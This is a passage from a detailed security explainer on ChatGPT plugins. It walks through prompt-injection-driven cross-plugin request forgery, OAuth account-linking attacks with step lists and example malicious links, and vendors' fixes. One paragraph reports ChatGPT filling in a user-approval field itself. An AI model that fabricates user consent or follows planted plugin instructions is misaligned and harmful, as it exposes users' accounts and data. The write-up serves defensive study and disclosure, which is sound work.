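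OpenAI does not appear to have given its own account of these exchanges. In its June 2023 post on the general problem, OpenAI called the safe use of tools by language models an open research question and said it was working to reduce the risk. Rehberger suspected that the post referred to his work and complained that it credited no one.

Iqbal and colleagues sent OpenAI their findings before publication. OpenAI thanked them but had decided that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that the issues put users and plugins at risk as well as the platform. OpenAI also asked them to report problems with the model itself, such as ignoring instructions, through a separate feedback form. One plugin's developer told the researchers about reporting an issue that only OpenAI could fix, and said OpenAI had not fixed it.

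Rehberger may have heard so little from OpenAI partly because the company had no obvious way to classify his report. Cross-plugin request forgery starts when a model follows instructions from the wrong text, which OpenAI could treat as a research problem about model behaviour. It ends with a change to someone's GitHub account, which happens on a plugin developer's server and which OpenAI could consider the developer's responsibility. OpenAI has not confirmed that it reasoned this way.

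### Confirmation by the developer or by the platform

OpenAI's rule left user confirmation to each developer. This was defensible because the developer knows which functions are dangerous and can word the question clearly. Zapier had also shown that a plugin could ask for confirmation on its own website, out of the model's reach. But that approach requires a website, a login and some knowledge of the attack, and many developers tried to get the confirmation through ChatGPT instead.

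The thread *Implementing User Confirmation Flow in ChatGPT Plugin* describes one developer's attempts to make ChatGPT get the user's confirmation. The developer added a request field for the user's approval, given in one of a few set phrases, and told ChatGPT never to fill it in itself. ChatGPT sometimes entered "go for it" when the user had not approved anything. An instruction in the manifest to get confirmation first did not work either. ChatGPT did ask the user after the developer made the field required and listed the permitted phrases in the API description. Another developer tried a similar approach, but ChatGPT filled in the field automatically.

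These developers were only trying to prevent accidents. An attacker could plant text instructing the model which phrase to use, and the plugin's server had no way to check whether the user had typed it.

Rehberger wanted OpenAI to solve the problem in ChatGPT so that individual developers would not have to. Every plugin call went through OpenAI's software, which could have paused the call and shown the user a prompt that the model could not answer. Iqbal and colleagues proposed going further by adding phone-style permissions and isolating each plugin, so that data could pass between plugins only under set rules. They acknowledged that sharing one conversation is part of why plugins work well together.

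Platforms still need a way to identify which calls are serious enough to interrupt the user, and they often rely on the developer for this. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that supports similar plugins, asks the user before any request other than GET and shows the data to be sent. According to Microsoft, developers can turn this prompt off for individual operations. Chat with Code would have been difficult to handle because it used the same address to read a file and to publish a repository, so a prompt naming only the address would not have shown the user which action was about to run. If the prompt had also shown the function and the repository's name, a user who had asked for a summary of a web page would have had good reason to refuse.

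Platform enforcement is the better default because it also covers plugins whose developers don't know about the attack. Under OpenAI's rule, one careless developer could expose an account. OpenAI has since moved toward platform enforcement. It now tells plugin developers to use the host application's confirmation prompts for destructive actions and to assume that injected instructions will reach their servers.

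Confirmation prompts of that kind do not cover reading data. Copilot does not ask again before retrieving data once the user has allowed it to connect to a plugin, and the update planned for Chat with Code covered only posting and deleting. Rehberger said that Chat with Code could also be used to steal private code.

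## The link that installed an attacker's plugin on a ChatGPT account

The attacks on Zapier and Chat with Code worked only against people who had installed those plugins. On 25 June 2023 Salt Labs, the research team of the security company Salt Security, found a way to install a plugin on someone else's ChatGPT account. The victim had to click one link, which led to OpenAI's own website. Salt Labs gave OpenAI the details on 10 July 2023. Carmel published them on 13 March 2024, along with two faults in plugin developers' own logins, at PluginLab and Kesem AI. OpenAI stopped new plugin installations six days later.

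The flaw was in ChatGPT's account linking. Other researchers have since found the same mistake, and two related ones, on many platforms that connect to outside services.

### How one click installed a plugin

The user approved a new plugin on the plugin's website, which sent the browser back to ChatGPT's callback with an authorization code. ChatGPT then installed the plugin without asking the user to confirm.

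This design relied on the plugin's website to get the user's approval, and ChatGPT could not check what happened there. A code arriving at the callback proved only that the plugin's server had issued it, and an attacker who owned the plugin could issue as many codes as they liked.

The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker writes a plugin with an OAuth login and gets an authorization code from it for their own account.
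2. The attacker puts the plugin's identifier and the code into ChatGPT's callback address, which gives a link of the form `https://chat.openai.com/aip/{malicious_plugin_id}/oauth/callback?code={attacker_code}`.
3. The attacker sends the link to the victim, who is logged in to ChatGPT and clicks it. The browser attaches the victim's cookies, so ChatGPT treats the request as the end of an installation that the victim began.
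4. ChatGPT exchanges the code with the attacker's server and installs the plugin on the victim's account.

A cautious victim who checked the link before clicking would have seen OpenAI's real domain.

### Why a link to the attacker's account harms the victim

The click connects the victim's ChatGPT to one of the attacker's accounts. It doesn't give the attacker a password or access to the victim's existing accounts. According to Carmel, many OAuth developers don't consider this kind of forced account linking a security problem, so they don't protect against it.

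In ChatGPT, the danger was that the attacker could receive what the victim typed after the plugin was installed. An attacker who wrote the plugin also wrote its description for the model, and could use it to instruct ChatGPT to forward almost everything to the plugin. ChatGPT would then send the victim's messages to the attacker's server as ordinary plugin calls, and Carmel points out that they might include passwords and other credentials.

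The attack still worked only if the plugin was active in the victim's chat and the model followed its description. Carmel gives no figures for how reliably ChatGPT forwarded messages, and doesn't say whether a newly installed plugin was switched on automatically. The victim could also have noticed an unfamiliar plugin in their list.

An attacker might have used the plugin to call the victim's other plugins as well as to eavesdrop. ChatGPT added whatever a plugin returned to the conversation, so the attacker's plugin could have returned instructions to call another plugin, such as one with access to the victim's email. This would have been cross-plugin request forgery that didn't require the victim to open a web page. Salt Labs did not describe this combination, but Rehberger's demonstrations suggest that it would have worked.

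### Why the state value did not help

ChatGPT included a `state` value in its installation links, but the value was not random, so an attacker could guess it and add it to the link. Testers later found weak `state` values in MCP servers too.

Carmel says that every affected company had fixed its flaws by 27 February 2024, but not how ChatGPT generated the `state` value or when OpenAI fixed the problem. He reproduces an installation link for Kesem AI, a plugin that Salt Labs investigated in September 2023, and the `state` in that link has the standard format of a randomly generated identifier. OpenAI may therefore have fixed the problem by then, though the format alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT checked the value properly.

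To reject an attacker's link, ChatGPT has to check that it issued the link's `state` value to the browser session that opens it. A random value alone would not have been enough, because an attacker could begin an installation on their own account, receive a fresh value from ChatGPT and put it in the victim's link.

With that check, ChatGPT would refuse the attacker's link if Ines, the invented user from the first section, clicked it without having started an installation. The check would also stop an attacker from connecting her ChatGPT to the attacker's account on a legitimate plugin. A confirmation page on ChatGPT's site would give her a second chance to notice the attack.

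Neither measure would stop Ines from choosing to install a malicious plugin that looked useful. If she did, the attacker's server would take part in a login she had started herself, with a valid `state` value. On many platforms, that was enough to attack her other linked accounts.

### Three different mistakes

The platforms described below made three mistakes that are easy to confuse because all three end with an account linked to the wrong person. In the table, "app" means any outside service a platform connects to, including a plugin.

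| Mistake | What the platform fails to check | What the victim does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof of who began the flow | Whether the browser returning with a code began the login | Opens the last link of a login that the attacker began | The victim's platform account uses the attacker's app account |
| Confusion between apps | Whether the code came from the app that the user chose | Begins linking the attacker's app | The attacker gets the victim's account at another app, or the victim's platform account uses the attacker's account there |
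| Session fixed by the attacker | Whether the person completing the login owns the platform account that will receive access | Opens the first link of a login that the attacker began, and completes it | The attacker's platform account uses the victim's app account |

Salt Labs found that ChatGPT did not verify who had started the installation flow. Most of the evidence on the other two flaws comes from a group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Samsung Research America.

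### How a malicious app reaches accounts at other apps

*Universal Cross-app Attacks*, a paper by Luo, Wang and colleagues for the August 2025 USENIX Security conference, examines platforms where outside developers can publish apps. The platforms it covers include workflow tools, voice assistants, smart-home systems and chatbots with plugins.

These platforms reverse the usual trust relationship in OAuth. When someone lets a little-known website read their Google Drive, Google runs the authorization server and the website is the client. When someone links an app to a platform like ChatGPT, the well-known company is the client, and the authorization server belongs to whoever published the app.

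Security researchers had described a related "mix-up" attack in 2015 and 2016. It required one of the authorization servers a website used for login to be malicious, which seemed unlikely because most websites offer only a few large, trusted providers. In a public app store, an attacker can introduce a malicious server by publishing an app that uses it.

The attacker in the study publishes an innocent-looking app and controls its login server, but can't read or alter the victim's network traffic. The platform's reviewers can't see how the login server works, and it can behave normally until they approve the app. Some platforms also let developers share unreviewed apps through a private link. The victim then has to start linking an account to the malicious app.

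What the attacker can do next depends on how the platform keeps track of which app the user is linking.

Many platforms rely on the `state` value, or the session connected to it, to record which app the user chose. This allows the attack outlined in the first section. The attacker first starts linking an honest app, such as Dropbox, to their own platform account and copies the login link. The malicious app's server later redirects Ines's browser to the honest app's login, keeping the `state` from the login she began.

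If Ines has linked Dropbox to this platform before, Dropbox may issue a code without asking her again. The platform sends the code to the attacker's server. The attacker then injects it into their own login and gains access to her Dropbox account. Luo and colleagues call this cross-app OAuth account takeover.

Other platforms give each app its own callback address and rely on that address to identify the app. To exploit this, the attacker first gets an unused authorization code for their own account at the honest app. When Ines starts linking the malicious app, that app's server sends her browser to the honest app's callback with the attacker's code and her valid `state`. The platform exchanges the code at the honest app and connects Ines to the attacker's account there, replacing any connection she already had.

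The second attack, cross-app OAuth request forgery, is unrelated to the similarly named cross-plugin request forgery and involves no planted text or language model. Its effect resembles that of the Salt Labs attack, but a valid `state` value doesn't prevent it. An app that syncs notes or calendars could copy all of the victim's data into the attacker's account. Luo and colleagues found that most platforms neither notify users that the linked account has been replaced nor display the change.

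PKCE stops neither attack. To steal a code, an attacker can put the challenge from their own login in the copied link. For the forgery, the attacker requests their own code using the challenge from Ines's login. The platform then presents her verifier, which matches that challenge. Three of the platforms in the study supported PKCE.

### The defence and its cost

The platform has to make sure that the same app starts and completes a login. Luo and colleagues recommend giving each app a unique identifier, storing it with the user's `state`, and including it in the app's callback address. The platform compares the two identifiers before exchanging the authorization code. In both attacks, one identifier belongs to the malicious app and the other to the honest one, so the platform can refuse the exchange.

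Only the platform can make this comparison. An honest app receives what looks like a normal request from the platform, so it cannot protect its users.

A platform that already uses separate callbacks can fix the flaw by changing its own code. If a platform uses one callback for all apps, every app's developer must also add the new address to the list that their login server accepts. Switching too early breaks the apps that haven't changed, but waiting for every developer may leave the flaw open indefinitely. Luo and colleagues suggest protecting each app as soon as its developer has made the change and showing an extra consent page for the others.

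An existing defence against mix-up attacks has the authorization server identify itself when it returns a code. Luo and colleagues explain that this doesn't work well here because separate apps on a platform, such as an official Dropbox app and another developer's Dropbox app, can use the same authorization server. The server's name then doesn't show which app the code is for. The defence also requires each app's server to support a newer standard, and a platform may have thousands of apps.

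### What "24 of 25" means

The group first presented its findings at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. Luo, Wang and colleagues reported in *One Hack to Rule Them All* that 24 of 25 platforms were vulnerable and that attackers could exploit 19 of them with one click.

The total of 24 affected platforms combines two kinds of attack, with eight platforms affected by both. Confusion between apps affected 16 of the 18 platforms that were open to outside developers, and session fixation affected 16 of all 25. The sample was limited to well-known platforms, so the result shows that large companies often made these mistakes but can't be used to estimate the rate among all services that use OAuth.

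The USENIX paper covers only confusion between apps. Of the 18 open platforms, 11 allowed account takeover and another five allowed request forgery. Nine were vulnerable to one-click attacks that didn't require the attacker to publish an app. The two that passed, Zapier and IFTTT (another service for connecting applications), already compared the app identifier in the callback with the one stored for the login. Zapier therefore checked account linking soundly, even though a web page had been able to misuse its ChatGPT plugin in 2023.

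To test so many platforms, the researchers built COVScan, a tool that intercepts the browser's traffic while a person links two existing apps.

- If A and B have the same callback address, the platform must be relying on the session to tell them apart, so account takeover is possible.
- If the addresses differ, the tool changes A's identifier in the callback to B's while the person links A. If the login still succeeds, the platform is ignoring the callback, and takeover is again possible.
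- If that login fails, the tool repeats the test with a code from B as well. Success means that the platform trusts the callback alone, which allows request forgery. Failure means that the platform has the right check.

The tool needs working accounts at the platform and at two apps, as well as control over the browser's traffic. It doesn't need a malicious app or knowledge of the platform's code, and it never sends a prompt, even when the platform is a chatbot. The researchers also carried out the attacks by hand, using their own accounts and unpublished test apps. Their results matched the tool's on all 15 platforms where they could use it. Google and Samsung had fixed the other three before the tool existed.

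By November 2024 the researchers had reported the flaws to the operators of all 16 platforms that failed the cross-app tests. Operators of 11 platforms had responded, and nine of those platforms had fixes in place. Six had adopted the full check, while three relied on an extra consent page, which works only if the user recognizes the malicious app and refuses.

### The one-click attack on Microsoft

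The most serious case was Microsoft Power Automate, which lets people automate tasks across applications. Its apps included Microsoft's own services, and because the platform trusted these, it never asked the user for consent to link them. The user still had to choose a Microsoft account on one page, but the attacker could skip that page by changing a parameter in the login link.

In the demonstration by Luo and colleagues, the attacker began linking a malicious, unpublished app and sent the victim the link for continuing the login. The victim's browser passed through the attacker's server to Microsoft's login, and Microsoft issued a code for the victim's Outlook email. Power Automate sent this code to the attacker's server before checking the user's session, so the check detected the mismatch too late to keep the code from the attacker.

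The attacker could then create a workflow that forwarded the victim's email. The flaw exposed more than 50 Microsoft applications and services and received a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. The victim didn't have to use Power Automate; being logged in to a Microsoft account in the browser was enough. Microsoft responded by redesigning how the platform connected to apps and asking developers to move to separate callbacks.

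### Was ChatGPT in the study?

Luo and colleagues give ChatGPT plugins as an example of the kind of platform they studied, but they don't name ChatGPT in their results. They tested Coze, a chatbot platform from the Chinese company ByteDance, and a second platform they identify only as "a leading LLM platform", with 180 million weekly users.

The unnamed platform identified each plugin by its own callback, as ChatGPT did, and was vulnerable to request forgery. When the researchers first examined it, it issued no `state` value. An attacker could therefore have used the simpler attack that Salt Labs found, in which the victim opens a callback link containing the attacker's code. After the researchers reported this, the platform's engineers added a compulsory `state` value. The platform could then verify who had begun a login, but it still didn't check which app had issued the code. The engineers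 fixed this after the researchers contacted them again.

The platform's size and the form of its callbacks make ChatGPT a likely candidate. But Carmel found a guessable `state` value in ChatGPT, while Luo and colleagues found none on the platform they tested. The two groups may have tested at different times or looked at different features, or the platform may not have been ChatGPT. The study is good evidence that a major chatbot with plugins had this second flaw, but it does not establish that ChatGPT did.

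### When the attacker begins the login and the victim finishes it

In a session fixation attack, the attacker sends the victim the first link of a login rather than the last, and gains access to the account the victim logs in to.

This happens when the part of a service that handles OAuth can't recognize the user. A phone app may open the login page in a separate browser, where the user isn't logged in to the app's service. A company may also run its login system at a different web address from its main site. In both cases the browser doesn't have the cookies that identify the user, so developers often put a session identifier in the link. Anyone who opens the link then continues the session of the person who created it.

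AI agents have made this arrangement more common. *Back to the Future*, a 2025 Black Hat talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues, describes services that handle OAuth for other developers' agents. An agent asks the service to create a "connection", a record of one user, one agent and one tool, and receives a login link for it. When someone completes the login, the service stores the access token under that connection. The service identifies the user only by the identifier the agent supplied, and it may be unable to tell who opened the link.

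Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems*, found 40 companies with products vulnerable to session fixation. A connector is the component through which an application reaches an outside service. The researchers also wrote a program that looks for the flaw in the code of Android apps. They tested it on 27 apps after confirming that each used account linking. It flagged 20 of the 23 vulnerable apps and none of the other four.

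One of the affected products was Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running AI agents. In the demonstration, the attacker uses an agent application to start linking a Dropbox account, then sends the login link to the victim. If the victim has already approved the application's access to Dropbox, Dropbox doesn't require approval again. AgentCore stores the victim's access token under the attacker's account, and the attacker can use the agent to reach the victim's files.

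PKCE doesn't detect the attack because every value in this login is genuine. The `state` value matches the browser's session because the link created that session. Websites normally prevent session fixation by replacing the session identifier at login, but that doesn't help here because the session already belongs to the attacker's account.

Amazon fixed the flaw by sending the browser back to the agent application after the Dropbox login. The user has a normal session there, so the application can check that the same person started and finished the login.

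The researchers also found confusion between apps in AgentCore. All of its customers' connectors shared one callback address. An attacker could sign up as a customer, create a malicious connector and use it to steal a code meant for another customer's Dropbox connector. This could work even if the other customer's application was completely closed to outside developers, because the attacker needed only an account at the shared service. Amazon gave each connector a unique callback and began checking it. Seven other services that managed OAuth for developers also had flaws that let attacks cross from one customer to another.

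### The proposed change to the OAuth guidance

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, has begun updating its security guidance in response. Its OAuth working group released its first version of the draft update on 1 December 2025. Two of the four authors, Luo and Fung, also worked on the studies above, so the draft isn't independent confirmation of their findings, although the working group did agree to adopt it.

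Würtele and colleagues treat the two newer mistakes separately. To prevent confusion between apps, they require the same comparison between the chosen tool and the callback that receives the code. A service with several customers must also tell those customers apart if its tool identifiers aren't unique. To prevent session fixation, the platform must check that the same user begins and completes the login. In both cases, the platform must stop a mismatched login before exchanging the code, which Power Automate failed to do. The older guidance already covers proof of who began a flow.

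In the July 2026 version of the draft, Würtele and colleagues now state explicitly that giving each tool a separate callback doesn't prevent account takeover unless the platform also makes the comparison. They also added a description of an attack on shared consent. Some intermediary services register once with a provider such as Google and reuse that registration for all their customers' applications. If a user approves access for one application, a malicious application using the same intermediary may get access without another prompt. The draft requires the intermediary either to register each application separately or to show its own consent page for each one.

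The July version is still a draft, and it expires on 7 January 2027 unless the working group replaces or approves it before then.

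## Account takeovers through PluginLab and Kesem AI

In September 2023, Salt Labs found two more flaws in login systems that served ChatGPT plugins. PluginLab, a framework for building plugins, issued an authorization code for any user to anyone who asked. Kesem AI, which made a charting plugin, sent a user's code to whatever web address was in the login link. Both flaws gave the attacker access to the victim's account, whereas the earlier flaw in ChatGPT's own callback connected victims to an account the attacker controlled.

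Both attacks ended in the same way. The attacker gave the victim's code to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT exchanged it for access.

### Redeeming a stolen code through ChatGPT

This attack is the authorization code injection described in the first section. An attacker who has a code for Ines's account at Branchline, the invented GitHub plugin, starts installing Branchline on their own ChatGPT account. As the browser returns to ChatGPT, the attacker replaces their own code with hers.

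ChatGPT's `state` check passes because the attacker did begin this installation in this browser. According to Lodderstedt and colleagues, Branchline should check three things when ChatGPT presents the code: whether the client's secret is correct, whether Branchline issued the code to this client, and whether the `redirect_uri` matches. The first two checks pass, and the third depends on how the attacker got the code.

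If Branchline accepts the code, the attacker can ask ChatGPT for a list of private repositories and get Ines's. The request is ordinary and contains nothing that should trigger a refusal. The attacker never enters Ines's ChatGPT account, so she won't find any unfamiliar conversations or plugins there.

A code should work only once, so the attacker needs a fresh one. PluginLab and Kesem AI each provided a way to get one.

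"Account takeover" here means taking over the account that the plugin keeps for the user. The attacker doesn't learn the victim's GitHub password and can do only what the plugin can do. SecurityWeek reported that the PluginLab flaw could give an attacker control of the victim's GitHub account, but Salt Labs demonstrated only reading a private file through AskTheCode, a plugin for asking questions about GitHub code. Access to private code is still serious because it often contains passwords and keys for other systems.

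### PluginLab issued codes without checking who asked

PluginLab handled login for plugins built with its framework, including AskTheCode. After a user approved access to GitHub, AskTheCode's page sent a request from the user's browser to PluginLab's server for an authorization code. The request identified the user by `memberId`. PluginLab returned a code for that member, and AskTheCode redirected the browser to ChatGPT with the code.

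PluginLab's server did not check that the request came from the member it named. Normally the browser would prove this by sending a cookie or token from the user's login. PluginLab accepted the `memberId` alone, which users can change because they control what their browser sends.

Carmel describes an attack that starts with nothing but the victim's email address:

1. The attacker works out the victim's `memberId` from the address.
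2. The attacker starts installing AskTheCode on their own ChatGPT account and intercepts the request to PluginLab.
3. The attacker replaces their own `memberId` with the victim's, and PluginLab returns a code for the victim.
4. The attacker passes the code to ChatGPT, which connects the attacker's ChatGPT account to the victim's AskTheCode account.

Carmel adds that the attacker could also talk to the plugin directly, without using ChatGPT.

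The attacker could request a new code from PluginLab instead of taking one from the victim's browser. The attack therefore needed no click from the victim, and caution about links would not have prevented it. The victim only had to have already installed the plugin and linked GitHub.

#### Why hashing the email address kept nothing secret

The `memberId` was a hash of the user's email address:

`memberId = SHA1(email address)`

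SHA-1 is a public function that turns any text into a 160-bit value, usually written as 40 letters and digits. The value looks random, and nobody can recover the text from it. But an attacker who already knows the email address can run SHA-1 on it and get the same `memberId`.

Hashing hides a value only if others can't guess it, and people routinely give their email addresses to strangers. GitHub users' addresses are especially easy to find because Git, the software that tracks changes to their code, records an email address with every change. Anyone can read those addresses in a public repository unless the author has hidden them.

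A newer hash function such as SHA-256 would have been just as easy to compute from a known email address. Cryptographers have broken SHA-1 for some purposes, such as digital signatures, but the attack did not rely on that weakness.

The attacker could skip the calculation, because another PluginLab endpoint, `requestMagicEmailCode`, accepted an email address and returned the matching `memberId` along with other data. Carmel could see no reason for it to do so.

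A long random `memberId` would have been harder to guess, but this second address would still have revealed it. The server needed to take the user's identity from their login session and refuse any request for a different member. Web security testers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, in which a server returns the requested record without checking whether the requester is allowed to access it. They test for it by creating two accounts, replacing the first account's identifier in a request with the second's, and checking whether the server returns the second account's data. The vulnerable request went from the browser to PluginLab's server, so a tester who only sent prompts to ChatGPT would have missed it.

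#### How one fault reached dozens of plugins

PluginLab was a framework that offered to handle OAuth logins, which were tedious for plugin developers to build. In *[BUG OAUTH]*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user called kevinpiac helped other developers fix a broken login, then recommended PluginLab because "we can manage all these hassles for you next time". Plugins built with PluginLab included ScholarAI, ChatOCR, KeyMateAI, ShowNotes and Perfect Chirp.

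According to Carmel, the flaw affected dozens of plugins. All of them relied on PluginLab's server to issue codes, so even developers who had made no mistakes were exposed and could not have fixed the problem alone. The `memberId` came from the email address, so an attacker could presumably have used the same value to look for a victim's account on multiple plugins.

The harm would have varied widely between plugins. An attacker would have gained less from a plugin that linked no outside account than from AskTheCode, which stored GitHub credentials. Salt Labs demonstrated the attack only on AskTheCode, and the figure of "dozens" doesn't show how many plugins held anything sensitive.

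Sharing a login server also made the repair simpler, since PluginLab could protect every plugin by changing its own code. OpenAI now strongly recommends that developers use an established identity provider (a company that runs logins for other services) rather than build their own login. This is generally good advice, because specialists are more likely to get the checks right. But a provider's mistake can affect every service that relies on it, and a young framework like PluginLab had not had much outside testing.

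### Kesem AI sent the code to any address

Salt Labs demonstrated the second fault on a plugin called Charts by Kesem AI. When a user installed it, ChatGPT sent the browser to a login link of this form, shortened here:

`https://app.kesem.ai/login?response_type=code&redirect_uri=https://chat.openai.com/aip/{plugin_ID}/oauth/callback&state=...`

Kesem AI logged the user in through Google, Microsoft or email and generated a code. It then sent the browser to the address in `redirect_uri` without checking that the address belonged to ChatGPT. An attacker could send a victim a link with `https://attacker.com` in place of ChatGPT's callback. When the victim opened it, Kesem AI sent the victim's code to the attacker's site.

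The attacker needed that click because Kesem AI, unlike PluginLab, checked who was making the request. It issued a code only for the person logged in on the browser that opened the link, so an attacker who opened it would have received a code for their own account.

Getting a victim to click the link was not hard, because it began with Kesem AI's real address and the attacker's address came later in a long string that few people would read. Carmel describes the transfer as automatic. A victim who wasn't logged in would presumably have seen the genuine login page first.

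The code in Carmel's example is unusual because its opening characters decode to the header of a JSON Web Token, a signed statement that a server can verify without looking anything up. OAuth allows codes in this form, but the server must keep a list of those it has already accepted, because the signature on a used code remains valid. It is unknown whether Kesem AI kept such a list. If it did not, a stolen code would have worked repeatedly until it expired.

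Salt Labs found the same fault in several other plugins, which it did not name. The mistake is much older than ChatGPT. Luo and colleagues call checking the `redirect_uri` one of two fundamental security requirements in OAuth, along with checking the `state`. Daniel Kennedy, an analyst at 451 Research, called the mistake "a well-trod problem" in TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins*, and expected researchers to keep finding old attacks that work on new platforms.

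A tester can check for this flaw with one account at the plugin and a site they control. They change the `redirect_uri` in the installation link to that site, open the link and see whether a code arrives.

### Plugins that checked only the domain

Some plugins checked only the domain of the `redirect_uri` and accepted any address on `chat.openai.com`. This kept the code from going straight to an outside site, but every plugin's callback was on that domain, including the callback of any plugin an attacker had written.

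Carmel explains this in two sentences. An invented example fills in the steps. Branchline's callback is the first address below, and the second belongs to Lanternfish, a plugin that the attacker owns:

`https://chat.openai.com/aip/plugin-branchline/oauth/callback`

`https://chat.openai.com/aip/plugin-lanternfish/oauth/callback`

1. The attacker sends Ines a link to Branchline's login page, with Lanternfish's callback in place of Branchline's: `https://branchline.example/login?response_type=code&redirect_uri=https://chat.openai.com/aip/plugin-lanternfish/oauth/callback&state=...`
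2. Ines opens it while logged in to Branchline. Branchline sees `chat.openai.com`, accepts the address and generates a code for her account.
3. Her browser goes to Lanternfish's callback with the code attached.
4. ChatGPT finds `plugin-lanternfish` in the address and assumes that Lanternfish issued the code. It sends the code to Lanternfish's server to exchange it for a token.
5. The attacker runs that server and saves the code. Branchline has not yet seen the code again, so it is still unused. The attacker installs Branchline on their own ChatGPT account and swaps in Ines's code.

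Ines's browser visits only Branchline and OpenAI, and it is OpenAI's own server that delivers her code to the attacker.

Step 4 assumes that ChatGPT used the identifier in the callback to decide where to send the code. The address format suggests this, and Luo and colleagues found that the large chatbot platform they didn't name worked this way.

Step 3 also requires a `state` value that ChatGPT will accept, and in mid-2023 an attacker could guess one. Once ChatGPT issued random values and tied each to a browser session, it could have rejected the callback in step 3 without passing the code to Lanternfish.

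The attacker would then have needed Ines to start installing Lanternfish herself. ChatGPT would give her browser a valid `state` and send it to Lanternfish's login page. That page would redirect her to Branchline, keeping the `state` and naming Lanternfish's callback. ChatGPT would detect nothing wrong, since Ines chose Lanternfish and a code arrived at Lanternfish's callback.

This version also gets past the defence that Luo and colleagues recommend for platforms, which is to check that the app the user chose matches the callback that receives the code. Here the user chose Lanternfish and the code goes to Lanternfish's callback, so the check passes. The defence relies on each app's login server accepting only that app's own callback, and Luo and colleagues say platforms should tell developers to allow no other. If Branchline checks only the callback's domain, the platform's check can't protect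 Branchline's users.

Checking part of the path may not be enough either. Suppose Branchline requires the address to begin with its own callback. The attacker could use this one:

`https://chat.openai.com/aip/plugin-branchline/oauth/callback/../../../plugin-lanternfish/oauth/callback`

The beginning matches, but a browser treats each `..` as an instruction to go up one level, so it ends up at Lanternfish's callback. When two programs read the same path differently like this, it is called path confusion. In *OAuth 2.0 Redirect URI Validation Falls Short, Literally*, Innocenti, Golinelli and colleagues (2023) tried path confusion and a related trick with duplicate parameters on 16 popular identity providers. They concluded that OAuth's guidance on checking these addresses left too much unspecified.

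### What exact matching and PKCE would have prevented

The table compares three protections from the first section: exact matching of the `redirect_uri`, a second comparison of it when ChatGPT exchanges the code, and PKCE.

| Fault | Exact matching | Second comparison at the exchange | PKCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PluginLab issued a code for any member | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Kesem AI accepted any address | Prevents the theft | Makes the stolen code useless | Fails if the attacker puts their own challenge in the link |
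| Some plugins checked only the domain | Prevents the theft | Makes the stolen code useless, if the comparison is exact | Fails if the attacker puts their own challenge in the link |

None of the three would have stopped the PluginLab attack, because the attacker went through a genuine installation with the correct callback and changed only the `memberId`. Even with PKCE, PluginLab would have tied the victim's code to the challenge from the attacker's session, and ChatGPT would then have presented the matching verifier.

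PKCE does not stop the redirect attacks because the attacker supplies the link, which can include the challenge from the attacker's own session. Luo and colleagues note that OAuth specialists call this the PKCE chosen challenge attack.

PKCE would still have made the attack less convenient. The victim would have had to click while the attacker's own installation was waiting to finish, and each waiting installation should be able to redeem only one code. Without PKCE, the attacker could post one link, collect codes from everyone who clicked, and redeem each code in a new installation before the code expired.

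The second comparison works only if Branchline has stored the address from the link that Ines opened. Lodderstedt and colleagues report that, at this stage, some providers check only whether the address fits the registered pattern. ChatGPT always sends the plugin's genuine callback, so it always passes that check. A plugin that checked only the domain in the first comparison might well have done the same in the second.

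### How the companies responded

Salt Labs reported the two faults to PluginLab and Kesem AI in September 2023 and published only after both had fixed them. Carmel says that PluginLab acted very quickly and thanks Kesem AI for its fix, but he doesn't describe either repair. He also doesn't say whether the unnamed plugins with the same redirect fault were fixed, though Salt said in its press release that all the issues were.

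PluginLab told Salt Labs that it had immediately started an internal investigation and found that "no user data has been compromised". It told its users the same in a notice. The company had reason to reassure its customers, and its records may not have been enough to confirm the finding. PluginLab's server didn't check who was asking for a code, so an attacker's request could have looked much like a real member's. Requests from one network address for many members' codes might have revealed an attack, but PluginLab did not publish what it had examined.

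Salt Security (2024) likewise reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. Yaniv Balmas, its head of research, told TechTarget that an attack was possible but "very theoretical", because attackers, like researchers, were struggling to keep up with generative AI. He expected them to catch up. OpenAI did not respond to TechTarget's request for comment.

Salt Security sells API security, and its press release announcing the flaws also promoted its product for finding such weaknesses. The company therefore had an interest in making the danger sound large and new, which is a reason for caution about phrases such as "control of an organization's account". There is less reason to doubt the flaws themselves, because Carmel published the requests and addresses involved, and PluginLab acknowledged and fixed its flaw. The press coverage adds little independent support. SC Media, for example,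 explains the `memberId` flaw clearly but relies on Salt's research.

### Salt's criticism of OpenAI's documentation

Carmel also blamed OpenAI's developer documentation, which explained how to build the login but covered security only lightly. He asked OpenAI to add a sentence to the documentation for both plugins and GPT actions on the importance of strictly checking the `redirect_uri`.

The forum thread with kevinpiac supports the complaint. It quotes the plugin documentation's description of the login link, which included ChatGPT's callback but not the `state` parameter. Developers later learned of the requirement from an error message, when ChatGPT began rejecting logins to unpublished plugins that didn't return a `state`. Plugins already in the store kept working without it. The thread probably dates from July 2023, because kevinpiac answered a similar question in *Updating ChatGPT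 Plugin to Use 'State'* (2023) on 21 July. OpenAI may have been reacting to Salt's report on ChatGPT's own callback, which Salt had sent it on 10 July.

Developers shared the responsibility, since the OAuth standard had explained the need to check the `redirect_uri` since 2012. But OpenAI had invited people who had never built a login server to build one, and it could easily have helped them because it knew the exact callback for every plugin. Its reviewers could have opened each plugin's login link with a changed callback and rejected any plugin that sent an authorization code there. That test needed only an account with the plugin, and it would have caught both the Kesem AI fault and the domain-only checks.

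As of February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT Action authentication*, the developer documentation for GPT actions, covered only part of the problem. It required developers to use `state` "for security reasons", but had no similar warning about the `redirect_uri`. Each GPT has its own callback address, and OpenAI told developers with several GPTs to allow each address, "or a wildcard depending on risk tolerance", without explaining the risk. A wildcard in place of the GPT's identifier would accept the callback of every GPT, including one that an attacker had built, which is nearly the same mistake as checking only the domain.

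OpenAI's instructions for its newer plugins, which connect through MCP servers, are stricter. *Authentication* tells developers to copy the exact callback into their login server's list of allowed addresses. ChatGPT only works with login servers that advertise support for PKCE. If the server identifies itself when it returns a code, ChatGPT also compares that name with the server it chose before exchanging the code. In the Lanternfish attack, a code that arrived with Branchline's name would fail this comparison. However, each developer's login server must still enforce the exact callback, and testers were still finding MCP servers in 2026 that didn't check it properly.

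## What automated scans of the whole plugin store found, 2023 to 2024

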